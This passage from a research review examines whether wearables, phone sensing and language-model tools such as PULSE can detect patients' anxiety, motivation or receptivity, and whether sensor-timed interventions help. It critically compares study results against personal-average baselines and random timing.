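The usual remedy for poor results on new people is *personalisation*, training a model partly on data from the person who will use it. This does improve scores. Akre-Bhide and colleagues cite a study of mood prediction in which accuracy was 78.7% when the model had trained on some data from the people in the test, and 59.4% when it had not. But a personalised model could score higher just by learning what someone usually answers, without learning to detect changes in their feelings.

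Two studies from 2026 tested this by comparing their models with a simple rule that predicts people will always feel the way they do on average. Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026), in *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, followed 133 adults in the St. Louis area for two weeks. Their phones recorded location, calls and screen use, and prompted them five times a day to report how sad, sluggish, worried and frustrated they had felt in the past hour. Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, studied 242 outpatients in Berlin with conditions such as depression and anxiety disorders, who wore a smartwatch for two weeks before therapy and answered questions eight times a day.

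Both teams combined the unpleasant feelings into one score from 1 to 7, so neither study measured anxiety alone. The table shows the predictions' average error in points. The two columns cover different people and questions, so errors are comparable only within a column.

| What the prediction was based on | Zhu and colleagues | Hammelrath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data, with no information about the individual | 0.89 | 0.93 |
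| The person's own average, with no sensor data | 0.66 | 0.600 |
| The best model, using sensors and personal data | 0.62 | 0.596 |

Most of the improvement comes from knowing the person's average. If Martin's average is 3, a program that predicts 3 every time will usually be fairly close, but it will never detect that he is frightened at seven in the morning. Only the best model's improvement over the personal average could reflect changes during the day, and it is 0.04 points in one study and 0.004 in the other.

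The gain of 0.04 was statistically significant, but Zhu and colleagues picked the best of several versions of their model by its results on the test data, which tends to inflate measured performance. They tested only the last four questionnaires from each person, about a day's worth right after the training period, so nobody knows how quickly the predictions would become outdated. The phone data did not significantly improve predictions of pleasant feelings.

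Personal averages also take effort to collect. Hammelrath and colleagues kept 24 patients out of the training data to test the models on new users. Without any answers from these patients, the models that used only sensor and context data were off by about 0.87 points, the same as predicting the group average. Using each patient's own average reduced the error to 0.68, but computing it required the first 80% of that patient's answers, around 70 questionnaires.

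Adding facts such as age, previous treatment and medication improved predictions for patients the models had trained on but made them worse for new ones. Perhaps the models had used these facts to identify individual patients and predict how each one usually feels, which doesn't help with new patients. Knowing that someone is 43, takes an antidepressant and has an Android phone can be enough to identify one patient among a couple of hundred.

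In *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026) found much the same after collecting phone data from 24 students for up to a year. Their best all-round model was personalised, but most of its predictive power came from an input that only identified the student.

### Emotion from the pulse in real life

Zhu's phones recorded no bodily signals, and Hammelrath's watch took a heart-rate reading only every ten minutes. The detailed shape of the pulse wave may hold more information. Kunc and colleagues tested this in Poland with people who wore a Samsung smartwatch in their daily lives for four weeks. They trained a neural network on more than two million unlabeled ten-second pulse recordings from 22 people, so that it would learn what real pulse data look like. They tested it on 24 other people, who had answered over 3,000 questions about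 whether they had just felt an intense emotion.

The network could tell from the pulse whether people were moving or still, with an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The F1 score combines the share of events a detector catches with the share of its reports that are correct. For intense emotions in people it had not trained on, the same network scored 0.45 or 0.46, no better than the 0.46 from guessing.

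The network did slightly better when its final training used only the person's own answers from the first days of the study, scoring 0.54 compared with 0.49 for guessing on the same days. Training it first on the 22 other people's recordings made no difference here, since a network that started from scratch did just as well.

The test may have been harder than detecting emotion in daily life. An earlier detector triggered many of the questions when it registered signs of emotion, so the "no" answers include its false alarms. Ten seconds may also be too short to capture an emotion. But the results are consistent with those of the Garmin studies, which compared stress scores with people's own ratings, and a faulty sensor is an unlikely explanation because the network did well with movement.

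### Who is missing from the figures

All these scores apply only to people who supplied enough data. Akre-Bhide and colleagues analysed 245 of 342 participants, Zhu and colleagues 133 of 179, Ahmed and colleagues 72 of 91, and Hammelrath and colleagues 242 of 403. Most of those excluded had answered too few questions or had too little sensor data. In Berlin, 81% of the patients analysed were fit for work, compared with 72% of those excluded, so the excluded patients may have been less well. A health service that gave the same watch to every patient should expect worse results than the published ones.

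Kunc and colleagues excluded people with a body mass index of 30 or more because their pulse signals were too poor, and note that optical sensors can be less accurate on darker skin. They also excluded people with heart disease or a mental disorder, and warn that such people should not use emotion detectors trained on healthy volunteers. Many people with type 2 diabetes would fall into at least one of these groups.

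### Voices and words

Studies of wearables for detecting anxiety have mostly used heart rate, movement and skin signals. Only two of the 21 studies in Abd-alrazaq's review used sound recordings, and the review gives no separate accuracy for them, so the 82% is weak evidence of how accurately anxiety can be detected from voice. Person-independent testing is particularly important for voice because voices are easy to tell apart. If a speaker who is usually anxious is in both the training and the test data, a model can get the right answer by recognising the speaker.

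Language models can use a patient's writing to assess worry, instead of inferring it from their pulse. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (Morgado, 2026) cites a study in which interviews by generative AI agreed with people's self-reported diagnoses better than standard rating scales did. But a diagnosis covers months, so we can't infer from this result whether a model could detect anxiety that began in the past ten minutes. Morgado also cites tests in which leading language models were inconsistent in longer psychiatric conversations.

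Detecting anxiety from patients' words is a way of asking them about it with fewer fixed questions. It shares the main weakness of asking, since the most worried patients may stay silent.

### What happens over a thousand moments

Suppose a detector like the camera in the earlier example checks Martin at 1,000 moments, and he is anxious at 100 of them. Its *sensitivity*, the share of anxious moments it catches, is 0.8. Its *specificity*, the share of calm moments it identifies as calm, is also 0.8. This performance is much better than any of the recent results from daily life.

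The detector catches 80 of the 100 anxious moments, but it also raises false alarms at 180 of the 900 calm ones (20%). More than two thirds of its 260 alarms are therefore false, because there are so many more calm moments than anxious ones. If Martin were anxious half the time, the same detector would raise 400 true alarms and 100 false ones, so four out of five would be right.

The table applies the same calculation to some of the detectors above, assuming 100 anxious moments in every 1,000. The UCLA team reported only an AUROC for anxiety, so that row is an estimate. It assumes the scores for anxious and calm moments follow equally wide bell curves, with the threshold halfway between them.

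| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the 2023 review | 0.79 | 0.92 | 79 | 72 | 52% |
| The invented detector | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| WatchAnxiety, with questionnaires | 0.58 | 0.63 | 58 | 336 | 15% |
| UCLA detector for anxiety | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53 | 421 | 11% |
| Tossing a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 | 450 | 10% |

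If the software checks every ten minutes while Martin is awake, it covers 1,000 moments in about ten days. The hypothetical detector would then send him about 25 messages a day, 17 of them when he was calm, and he would probably mute it within a week.

Raising the threshold would reduce the number of messages, but it would not make a weak detector accurate. Suppose a higher threshold limits the invented detector's false alarms to 2% of calm moments. With the same bell curves, it would catch about 36 of the 100 anxious moments and raise 18 false alarms. That is about five messages a day, two-thirds of them justified, which might be acceptable for a breathing exercise. At the same false-alarm rate, the UCLA detector would catch about 3 anxious moments and also raise 18 false alarms.

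### Prompts

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the programme responds to an alarm. Telling a calm person to calm down is annoying and might worry them, whereas asking how they feel takes them two taps. A weak detector may therefore be more useful for deciding when to ask than for deciding what to say. In the Polish study, questionnaires triggered by an earlier detector collected over 37% more reports of emotion than questionnaires at random times. Zhu and colleagues likewise suggest that phone data could let a programme ask less often, but they do not think it can replace asking.

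Martin's glucose readings are also a much better trigger than his pulse. His meter sends them to his phone, so the programme could ask him a short question right after a high one, without any emotion detector. It could do the same for other predictable worries, such as a scan or an appointment already in the patient's calendar.

### Clinicians

Sending individual alarms to a nurse would be unworkable. With 40 patients like Martin and the invented detector, she would get about 1,000 alarms a day, nearly 700 of them false. With detectors that researchers have tested in daily life, an even larger share would be false. She would also learn very little from the lack of an alarm. Martin is anxious at 10% of moments, and he would still be anxious at about 9% of the moments when the UCLA detector raised no alarm.

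Morgado stresses that an AUROC alone is a poor guide to whether a detector would benefit patients. Clinicians also need its sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it will use, and evidence that its probabilities are calibrated. For example, of 100 patients rated "80% likely to be anxious", about 80 should be anxious. Clinicians also need to know whether acting on the alarms does more good than harm, given how much a missed case matters compared with an unnecessary call.

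A score could be well calibrated on average without showing when a patient is anxious. A program that shows Martin's personal average all day would correctly report how often he is anxious, and that may be all his nurse needs to plan his care. She could get the same information by giving him a short questionnaire at his next appointment.

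## Can a system tell whether a patient is motivated?

Fear usually speeds up the pulse, but researchers have not agreed on a bodily sign of motivation. Motivation is a wish directed at a particular goal, and it can accompany almost any bodily state. Martin can be calm or agitated, rested or worn out, and still want to keep his sight. He can also be keen to walk and unwilling to test at the same moment, and a single pulse reading can't reflect both.

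Designers therefore rely on proxies, which are things a system can record that tend to correlate with motivation. The usual ones are whether patients followed their treatment in the past, how often they use the app, how hard they work during exercise, and what they say. All of these also depend on factors other than motivation.

### Records, clicks and promises

Past adherence is easy to collect because glucose meters and pharmacies already keep records. Martin's record shows that he skips his after-lunch test day after day, and a program could easily label him unmotivated, though he skips it out of fear. The opposite mistake is harder to spot. Suppose a woman takes every tablet because her daughter fills the pill box and watches her swallow. Her record is perfect, but she may miss doses when her daughter goes on holiday. Self-determination theory distinguishes this kind of motivation from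 her own desire to take the tablets, but her record would look the same in both cases.

App use can also make patients look less or more motivated than they are. A man who has learned his back exercises by heart stops opening the videos because he no longer needs them, but a system that counts sessions would flag him as losing interest. A frightened patient might open the app fifteen times a day to look at the same glucose figure and get a high engagement score.

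What patients say is more direct evidence of their motivation. But a man whose nurse asks whether he will do his exercises this week knows which answer she hopes for. "I can't be bothered" is no more reliable, since it could come from someone who is depressed or in pain. A nurse or a chatbot can at least ask a follow-up question, which isn't possible with a pharmacy record.

### Effort in rehabilitation

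Therapists mostly judge engagement by watching the patient, and some rate it on a short scale after each session. Rehabilitation machines can take more precise measurements. For example, a hypothetical patient is relearning to lift his arm after a stroke while a robot supports his forearm. Force sensors record how much of the force he supplies in each lift, electrodes record his muscle activity, and a camera can follow where he is looking. He supplies 60% of the force over the first ten lifts and 35% by the fortieth.

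He may just be tired, but a simple program would conclude that he is giving up and send him encouragement. The electrodes can sometimes detect muscle fatigue, because a muscle's electrical signal shifts towards lower frequencies as it tires. They cannot detect the general exhaustion that many people have after a stroke, which doesn't start in the muscle. The robot may also be the cause, because even healthy people who are trying tend to work less when a machine does part of the job. The system could check by reducing its help for one lift. If he makes up the difference, he still had the strength, and if he doesn't, he probably needs a rest.

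Mistaking fatigue for low motivation is a serious error, because the system then encourages the patient to continue when he should stop. Heart rate does little to distinguish the two in patients on beta blockers, whose pulse stays low when they work hard. Even a perfect measure of effort would cover only the session with the therapist. It would not show whether the patient will practise alone at home, which is probably more important.

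### Wanting help and being free to take it

Another approach is to predict something narrower than general motivation. In *PULSE*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether cancer survivors wanted to change how they were feeling and whether they were available for support. One can be true without the other, as when someone wants to feel better but is in a meeting. Neither is the same as wanting to take tablets or exercise, so even perfect predictions would leave part of Martin's problem unsolved.

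The data came from an earlier study of 407 American adults who had been diagnosed with cancer within the past five years. For five weeks, their phones recorded movement, location, screen use and sleep. Three times a day, participants answered a survey on their feelings, including both questions above, and wrote a short diary entry about the reasons for those feelings.

PULSE uses a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to predict the two answers. Most earlier systems hand the model a fixed summary of the phone data. PULSE instead gives it eight tools and lets it choose what to look up:

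- Two tools give an overview of the day, as a summary or a timeline.
- Two fetch detail on one kind of data, such as screen use in the past three hours.
- One compares a figure with the person's usual level at that time of day.
- One returns the person's own answers about wanting and being available for support over the past two weeks.
- One finds similar days in the person's past.
- One finds similar cases among 349 other participants, with the answers those people gave.

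Ordinary code does the counting, because language models can be unreliable at arithmetic on tables. The model usually makes 6 to 12 queries before it answers, which takes 30 to 90 seconds.

One example shows how much a person's history can affect the prediction. A participant wrote in the diary about a close friend's funeral that day and a mother's failing health. The phone had been still, with two minutes of screen use by mid-morning, and in most similar cases, other people had strongly wanted to feel different. But this participant had reported both wanting support and being available for it on only 6% of earlier occasions. The model correctly predicted that the participant had little wish to change the feeling.

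Wang and colleagues tested PULSE on 4,112 diary entries from 50 people, with and without the entry the person had just written. The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 0.5.

| System | Wants to change the feeling | Available for support |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model, phone data only | 0.501 | 0.496 |
| Language model with a fixed summary, no current diary | 0.507 | 0.542 |
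| PULSE, no current diary | 0.651 | 0.713 |
| Simpler trained model, phone data and diary | 0.681 | 0.603 |
| Language model with a fixed summary and diary | 0.655 | 0.552 |
| PULSE with the diary | 0.743 | 0.722 |

Adding the diary raises the score for wanting to feel different by 0.092 and the score for availability by only 0.010. Wang and colleagues suggest that people write about their feelings and worries, which bear directly on whether they want to feel different. Availability depends more on what someone is doing, and the phone records some of that even without a diary entry.

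This can't be the whole explanation, because predictions from phone data alone are poor. The conventional model did no better than guessing, and a model that used only the time of day and recent movement reached just 0.540 for availability. PULSE "without the diary" still has the person's earlier answers, which may account for much of its performance.

### Who is available, or when?

Suppose Anna is available at 90 of 100 moments and Ben at 20 of 100. A program that always answers "yes" for Anna and "no" for Ben correctly identifies 90 of the 110 available moments and 80 of the 90 unavailable ones. Its balanced accuracy over both people is 85%, but for either person alone it is 50%, because the program gives that person the same answer at every moment.

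Something similar seems to have happened with availability. When Wang and colleagues calculated balanced accuracy for each person separately and averaged the results, the availability score for PULSE with the diary fell from 0.722 to 0.603. The score for wanting to feel different fell less, from 0.743 to 0.698. So PULSE has learned something about when people want help, but for availability it has learned largely who tends to be free. Like the personal averages for mood, that isn't much use in choosing which hour to offer someone help.

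The best version also has a practical drawback. The test compared its predictions with the answers people tapped in the same survey as the diary entry. A patient who is already writing about the day could answer one more question, which would make the prediction unnecessary. PULSE is most useful when the patient writes nothing, and in that case its score for predicting whether the patient wants to feel different is 0.651.

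Even that figure comes from hiding diary entries that people had written, so Wang and colleagues did not test moments when people wrote nothing. The 50 people were also unusually diligent, answering 74 to 96 of about 105 surveys each, whereas the whole group answered 55%. Ninety per cent were women and 94% were white. The test used data already collected, and nobody received support based on a prediction.

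PULSE was more accurate when its stated confidence was higher, which is useful for a system that should sometimes hold back. When its confidence was at least 0.85, it was 92% accurate on whether people wanted to feel different. But only 348 of the 4,112 entries reached that level, and some of them may come from people whose answers hardly ever change.

### Interested in what?

How often patients seem to want help depends heavily on the question they are asked. *Identifying Time-Variant Predictors of Interest in Completing Brief Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Daniel, Kinchen and colleagues, 2025) analysed another question from the same surveys, which listed kinds of short exercise and asked which, if any, people would have liked in the past hour. People chose at least one in 87% of the surveys they completed. In the PULSE test, people answering the same kind of survey reported wanting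 to change the feeling only 35% of the time and being available 64% of the time. A programme could therefore turn out very different depending on which of these measures its designer used for "motivation".

People were more interested in help when they felt worse or were in more pain than usual, and the kind of help they wanted also changed. Guided relaxation was the most popular choice overall, but when people felt worse than usual they leaned towards other kinds of help, such as reducing worry or getting support from others. When their pain rose, relaxation became more attractive than most of the alternatives. They favoured help with setting goals when they were in a better mood than usual. These findings suggest that a programme shouldn't respond to every sign of stress with a breathing exercise, and that a bad morning is the wrong time to discuss Martin's exercise targets.

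These are answers to a hypothetical question, since the phones never offered the exercises. Ticking "guided relaxation" takes less effort than doing it.

### Catching people at the right moment

Receptivity studies send people real prompts and record how they respond. In *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment*, Mishra, Künzler and colleagues (2020) tested a chatbot that encouraged 83 participants to walk more over three weeks. The app randomly chose one of three ways to time each message: a fixed model trained on an earlier study in Switzerland, a model that kept learning from each person after the first week, or a random time.

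The two models improved receptivity by up to 40% compared with random timing. Over the three weeks, responses to randomly timed messages declined, while responses to messages timed by the model that kept learning improved. This is a good result from a fair comparison. An earlier trial of a stress-management app, which Mishra and colleagues discuss, found no difference between well-timed and random notifications. They put this down to poorly chosen phone data and too little data on each person. Both studies mainly measured how people responded to messages, and a person who replies to a chatbot may not go for a walk.

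Sahu, Sneh and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions*, distinguished between responding to a prompt and being willing to act on a suggestion. Their app prompted 70 students in India every hour from morning to evening for two weeks. Students who responded reported what they were doing and whether they were alone. A bandit algorithm, which learns from its earlier choices, then picked a suggestion such as neck rolls or listing their good qualities. The students could answer "yes", "no", or "yes, but not feasible right now".

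The students answered 8,162 prompts and missed 2,525. They were least likely to answer, and slowest to do so, near sports facilities, but those who did answer there were the most willing to do the task. A system would avoid sending prompts there if it learned only from response rates, but would prioritize sending them there if it learned from willingness.

Willingness also varied surprisingly with activity. In a preliminary survey, students had judged every suggestion feasible while relaxing, but in the study itself, relaxing students were the least willing to follow the suggestions, and those who were exercising or eating were the most willing. Part of this gap may come from the suggestions on offer, since the app gave exercising students only the ten that the survey had rated reasonably feasible, but gave relaxing students all sixteen. Still, having free time doesn't by itself make someone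 want to do a well-being task. One student would happily do neck rolls while studying alone but would be embarrassed to do them in a library, and a phone's location reading would not reveal the difference.

Nobody in this study had to carry out the task, and the app did not check whether anyone did. The bandit had no comparison group in the field, so we can't tell from its good average score whether learning helped.

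Choosing moments when people tend to reply may also mean missing them when they feel worse, which is when Daniel's survivors wanted more help. *Towards the Understanding of Receptivity and Affect in EMAs* (2023) found that people had more negative emotions when they did not respond. This is weak evidence, because nobody had reported those emotions and the researchers had to infer them with machine learning. If the finding holds, a programme that aims for replies will learn to write to people when they feel fine, and will probably learn not to write to Martin at seven in the morning.

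People can also describe their day in advance. Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues (2026), in *Graphing the Everyday*, had 16 people talk through their routine with a voice assistant, which turned the conversation into a map of events, places and free time. People don't describe a day in order, and the software often split one event into several, but participants checked the map and were willing to correct it. They also pointed out that free time might come when they had no energy. A motion sensor can't show that either, because it records that someone is sitting still but not whether they are resting, working or stuck.

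### What a question costs

Answering too many survey questions tires people. Panjer, Stegmann and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Momentary Assessment for Assessing Affect Patterns Associated With Depression*, invited 158 Dutch cancer survivors to answer 22 questions three times a day for six weeks. Only 33 agreed. Each survey took five to ten minutes, for a total of 10 to 21 hours over the study. Those who stayed to the end answered 67% of the surveys on average. Most thought three a day was too many, and many admitted to becoming careless, partly because the questions always came in the same order. Most had no mood problems, so patients who were struggling might have had more reason to persist.

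A single question is a much smaller burden. In *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text*, Harry, Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) asked 458 students every two weeks for an academic year what concerned them most. The median answer was three words long. Answers such as "Money", "My injury" and "Midterms coming up" give reasons that the rings the students wore could not. A ring could detect that a student was sleeping badly, but not whether the cause was an exam, a break-up or a cold. The wording of the answers was only loosely related to sleep and activity, and none of the links remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Such short answers can't replace the ring, but they may well be enough for deciding what kind of help to offer.

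A rough calculation can compare sensing with asking. In 100 moments like those in the PULSE test, the patient would want to feel different at 35. If PULSE without the diary is right 65% of the time, whether or not the patient wants help, it would catch about 23 of those 35 moments and also offer help at about 23 moments when the patient didn't want it. If patients answer 55% of the time, as Daniel's participants did, asking directly at all 100 moments would catch about 19 and produce no unwanted offers, but it would interrupt them 100 times. Daniel's participants also had up to two hours to reply and earned up to $100 for taking part, so ordinary patients would probably answer less often or too late.

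Sensing is therefore better for facts about the moment, such as whether Martin is driving, and for behaviour that a device records directly, such as whether he tested. Asking is better for wishes and reasons, particularly those that last. Martin's reason for skipping the after-lunch test is probably the same on Thursday as it was on Monday, so the programme can ask about it once, on a quiet evening, and rely on the answer for a few weeks. It might offer four choices: "it hurts", "I forget", "I don't see the point" and "I'd rather not know". The last one calls for a different conversation from the other three, and no proxy would have told the four apart. If he doesn't answer and his meter records nothing, the programme has very little to go on, and his nurse should ring him.

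## Does acting on the reading help patients?

Programmes that offer people support during daily life improve mental health slightly, on average. So far there is little evidence that sensors make these programmes work better, and few trials have tested whether the programmes lead patients to do more self-care.

A programme can help patients even if its sensor does not, so evidence that the programme works is not enough to show that the sensor does. Suppose Martin gets a wristband, a set of breathing exercises, two friendly messages a day and a researcher who rings when the strap slips, and three months later he is less anxious. The wristband may have helped, but so may the exercises, the messages or the phone calls, or he may have improved over time anyway.

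### One coin toss or hundreds

In an ordinary randomised trial, researchers assign each person once, by chance, to the programme or to a comparison group, and compare the groups weeks or months later. If the comparison group gets nothing, the trial measures the effect of the whole programme. To find out what the sensor adds, researchers have to give the comparison group the same exercises and the same number of messages, sent at random or fixed times.

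In a *micro-randomised trial*, each time the programme could send a person a message, the software decides at random whether to send it. Researchers then compare the next few minutes or hours with and without the message. Martin is compared with himself, so his temperament, his tablets and his twenty years of diabetes can't explain the difference.

To test the detector as well as the message, the software has to decide at random whether to send the message, both when the detector registers stress and when it registers calm. The table shows invented results for a patient who rates his stress from 1 to 5 two hours after each decision.

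| | Message | No message | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector registers stress | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 lower |
| Detector registers calm | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 lower |

Here a message helps by 0.3 points more when the detector sets its timing. If the effect were 0.4 in both rows, a simple timer would work as well as the wristband.

Micro-randomised trials measure short-term effects much better than long-term ones. A message that relaxes Martin at ten o'clock may make no difference to his blood sugar a year later. Because everyone in the trial gets some messages, there is also no untreated group to compare him with at that point.

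### What the whole package achieves

*Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025) pooled 23 studies with 2,563 adults. The programmes ran on phones for one week to six months, and about half of them taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. The average benefit over the control groups was a Hedges' g of 0.15.

Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.15 means that about 56% of programme users ended up better off than the average person in the control group, compared with 50% if the programmes did nothing. On an anxiety questionnaire where scores typically vary by 5 points either way, a g of 0.15 is a difference of three quarters of a point. The margin of error for g runs from 0.05 to 0.26, which changes the 56% to between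 about 52% and 60%.

The benefit seems to be for symptoms. The effect on depression and anxiety was 0.21, while the effect on well-being was practically nothing (0.03), though the difference could be due to chance. Von Lützow and colleagues rated only one of the 23 trials as having a low risk of bias, mostly because people dropped out or did not use the programmes as intended.

They also report that the benefits last for up to six months, with an effect of 0.65 at follow-up. That is more than four times the 0.15 at the end of treatment, but the 0.15 is a comparison with control groups. The 0.65 compares people with their own scores before the programme, so it includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. At the end of treatment, what seems to be the same before-and-after comparison gives 0.35 to 0.41, which suggests that more than half of the improvement at that point happened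 in the control groups too.

Sensing probably accounts for little of the 0.15. Von Lützow and colleagues classed only 8 of the 23 programmes as just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs), which adjust to the user's current state. The other 15 were simpler, and some sent support at fixed times. The programme they single out as highly adaptive, an app for cancer patients, timed its support by tracking symptoms and app use. They did not compare programmes that used sensors with those that did not, and they complain that the trials describe their decision rules too poorly.

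A narrower review, *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* (van Genugten, Thong and colleagues, 2025), had found five mental-health programmes by August 2023 whose designers called them JITAIs. Only one tried to detect a feeling from the body, using a wireless heart sensor to look for stress in pregnant women. Another used a continuous glucose sensor to detect binge eating, purging and fasting in people with bulimia. The other three relied on what patients and clinicians entered. The glucose sensor is the closest to what Martin needs, because it records the effects of the behaviour the programme is meant to change, and nobody has to guess a feeling from it.

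The pooled results show little about self-care, even for the trials that dealt with it. The 23 studies include trials of an app to help cancer patients take their medicines and a lifestyle coaching app for people with fatty liver disease. For both, the meta-analysis used a measure of well-being, which makes sense in a review of mental health but does not show whether patients took their medicines.

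### A sensor against a random timer

*Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (2025), from the University of Graz in Austria, is the most direct comparison of a sensor with chance. Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger ran one trial with 60 people and another with 50, most of them healthy students in their early twenties. Everyone wore a sensor that recorded heartbeats and movement.

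On the first day, the software learned how each person's heart rate variability (HRV) normally changes with movement. Over the next three days, it sent a prompt whenever HRV had been clearly lower than movement would explain for 13 of the past 28 minutes. It also sent prompts at random times. After either kind of prompt, the person rated their stress and brooding, did a one-minute exercise and then rated both again.

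In the first trial, people did a slow breathing exercise, inhaling for four seconds and exhaling for six. Stress fell by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and it made no difference whether the exercise was triggered by the sensor or at random. In the second trial, people either paid attention to their breathing or looked closely at a nearby object. Stress fell by 0.07 points, and neither the trigger nor the type of exercise mattered. Brooding fell by about 0.1 in both trials, again regardless of the trigger.

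Timing the prompts by sensor did affect the heart. HRV was about 30% lower before these prompts than before random ones, and over the next ten minutes the exercise closed about a third of that gap in the first trial and a quarter in the second. Very low readings tend to rise by themselves, so the team also looked at similar dips that no prompt had followed, and HRV rose less after those. This check is sensible but not randomised. Some of the unprompted dips came within an hour of an earlier prompt, when the software sent no new ones, so they may differ from the others. Randomly choosing which dips triggered a prompt would have shown whether the prompts caused the larger rise.

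The title calls both trials micro-randomised, but the software never randomly withheld the exercise, so the drop in stress could come from the exercise, from a minute's break, or from answering the same question twice within a few minutes. Schwerdtfeger and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that distraction explains most of the drop.

Sensing could still be useful despite this result. In the first trial, only 20 of the 60 people received a sensor-triggered prompt. The average stress rating was about 2 out of 5 in both trials, which left little room for improvement, and more distressed patients might respond differently.

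Still, it would have been hard for sensor-timed messages to do better than randomly timed ones. Suppose that a message lowers stress by 0.4 points in someone who is anxious and does nothing for someone who is calm, and that Martin is anxious at 10% of moments. The average benefit of a message then depends on the share of messages that reach him when he is anxious. The table shows this benefit for random timing and three detectors, two of them from the accuracy calculation for Martin's thousand moments.

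| How the programme picks the moment | Share of messages that arrive when he is anxious | Average benefit per message |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 0.04 |
| WatchAnxiety, with questionnaires | 15% | 0.06 |
| The invented detector, with 80% sensitivity and specificity | 31% | 0.12 |
| A perfect detector | 100% | 0.40 |

A gap of 0.02 points is far too small for a 50-person trial to detect. If the exercise helps at any time of day, as it seemed to in Graz, the benefit would be the same in every row and even a perfect detector would only reduce interruptions. Sensor-triggered support has an advantage only if the help works mainly at bad moments and the sensor can find them, and the evidence for both is weak.

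### Smokers, stress and missed moments

Researchers have taken sensor-triggered support furthest in helping people stop smoking, because stress often precedes a relapse. Vinci, Sutton and colleagues gave 38 smokers a chest strap and two wrist sensors for the two weeks around their quit day (*Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, 2025). The software was supposed to detect strong negative feelings and smoking, then randomly send or withhold a short message. A typical message asked the smoker to notice where in the body they felt their breathing most.

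Despite extensive testing beforehand, the system did not detect strong negative feelings or smoking as planned, so the team could analyse only moments that the software had classed as calm or smoke-free. In the second week, people reported fewer negative feelings after a message than when the software had sent none. This analysis covered only people who had worn the sensors and done most of the exercises, so the result applies to cooperative users at moments when they weren't especially upset. The effect of messages during strong negative feelings or smoking, which the team had built the sensors to detect, remains untested.

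At the end of treatment, 34% of the smokers had quit, compared with 21% a month later. But they had also received nicotine replacement and counselling, and there was no comparison group, so the effect of the messages is unknown.

*Sense2Stop* (Battalio, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned trial that would provide data for all four cells of the first table above. It would enrol 75 smokers in Chicago, whose sensors would label every minute "probably stressed" or "probably not stressed". For ten days after they quit, the software would randomly send or withhold prompts in both kinds of minute, sending about three a day. Each prompt would open an app with a stress-management exercise. The researchers would then check whether the smoker was stressed, or had smoked, in the next two hours.

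They wanted prompts at calm moments because stress takes up attention, so a stressed smoker may be less able to use help even though they are more likely to need it. If the effect on attention is stronger, the best time to teach a coping skill is when the smoker is calm, and a stress detector would be useful for identifying when not to send prompts.

The registry entry, Northwestern University's *Sense2Stop*, lists the trial as completed, but its main result does not seem to have been published. *Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses based on high-frequency sensor data* uses recordings from the three days before the smokers quit, when the randomised prompts had not yet begun. Only 45 of the 75 people had enough sensor data for that analysis.

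### Asking and sensing together

A fast pulse can mean fear or delight, so it seems reasonable to also ask people how they feel. Bögemann, Krause and colleagues (2026) did this in *Triggering just-in-time adaptive interventions* with 215 students in Germany, the Netherlands, Israel and Poland who had raised levels of emotional problems. A phone prompted them to report their mood ten times a day, and a wristband recorded their skin conductance, heart rate and movement in the ten minutes before each questionnaire.

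The software combined the answers and the signals into one stress score, compared it with a threshold for that person, and offered an exercise if the score was high enough. The team aimed to prompt each person during the most stressful 30% of their day, however calm that person was, so that everybody would practise the exercises regularly. A prompt therefore meant that someone was more stressed than usual, but not necessarily in trouble.

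The technology mostly worked, with usable body data for 68% of the questionnaires, but the students answered only 43% of the questionnaires and did 43% of the exercises. The software triggered about 1.6 exercises a day per student, so the average student did roughly five a week.

Bögemann and colleagues leave the question of whether the exercises worked to a later paper. They randomly assigned the students to one of two exercises, one about seeing a situation more positively and the other about rewarding experiences. Because the same trigger prompted support in both groups, comparing them cannot show what the trigger adds.

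*Multimodal Personalized Mobile Health Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Occupational Stress Management* (Kunas, 2026) reports a six-week trial of an app called RELAX with 46 employees. RELAX offered one of 179 short exercises when heart rate variability, measured by an armband, crossed personal thresholds in two consecutive five-minute periods, or when the user reported a bad mood. In the second half of the trial, one group's app learned from each user's own ratings of the exercises, and the other group's app learned from everyone's combined ratings.

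Employees recalled less long-term stress at the end than at the start, and felt less agitated about their latest stressful event. Their work-related stress and their agitation at the moment of answering did not change. One HRV measure rose, and the app treats high values of that measure as a sign of stress. With this many measures, one or two are likely to improve by chance, and the drop in long-term stress was only just statistically significant. Personal ratings worked no better than combined ones. The trial had no untreated group, so the app may not have caused the improvements.

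In *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025) used phone questionnaires rather than sensor data to decide when to encourage 25 people waiting for therapy to contact friends or family. Each person received about 15 prompts in 18 days. The study was micro-randomised, but it was small and designed to test whether the approach was practical.

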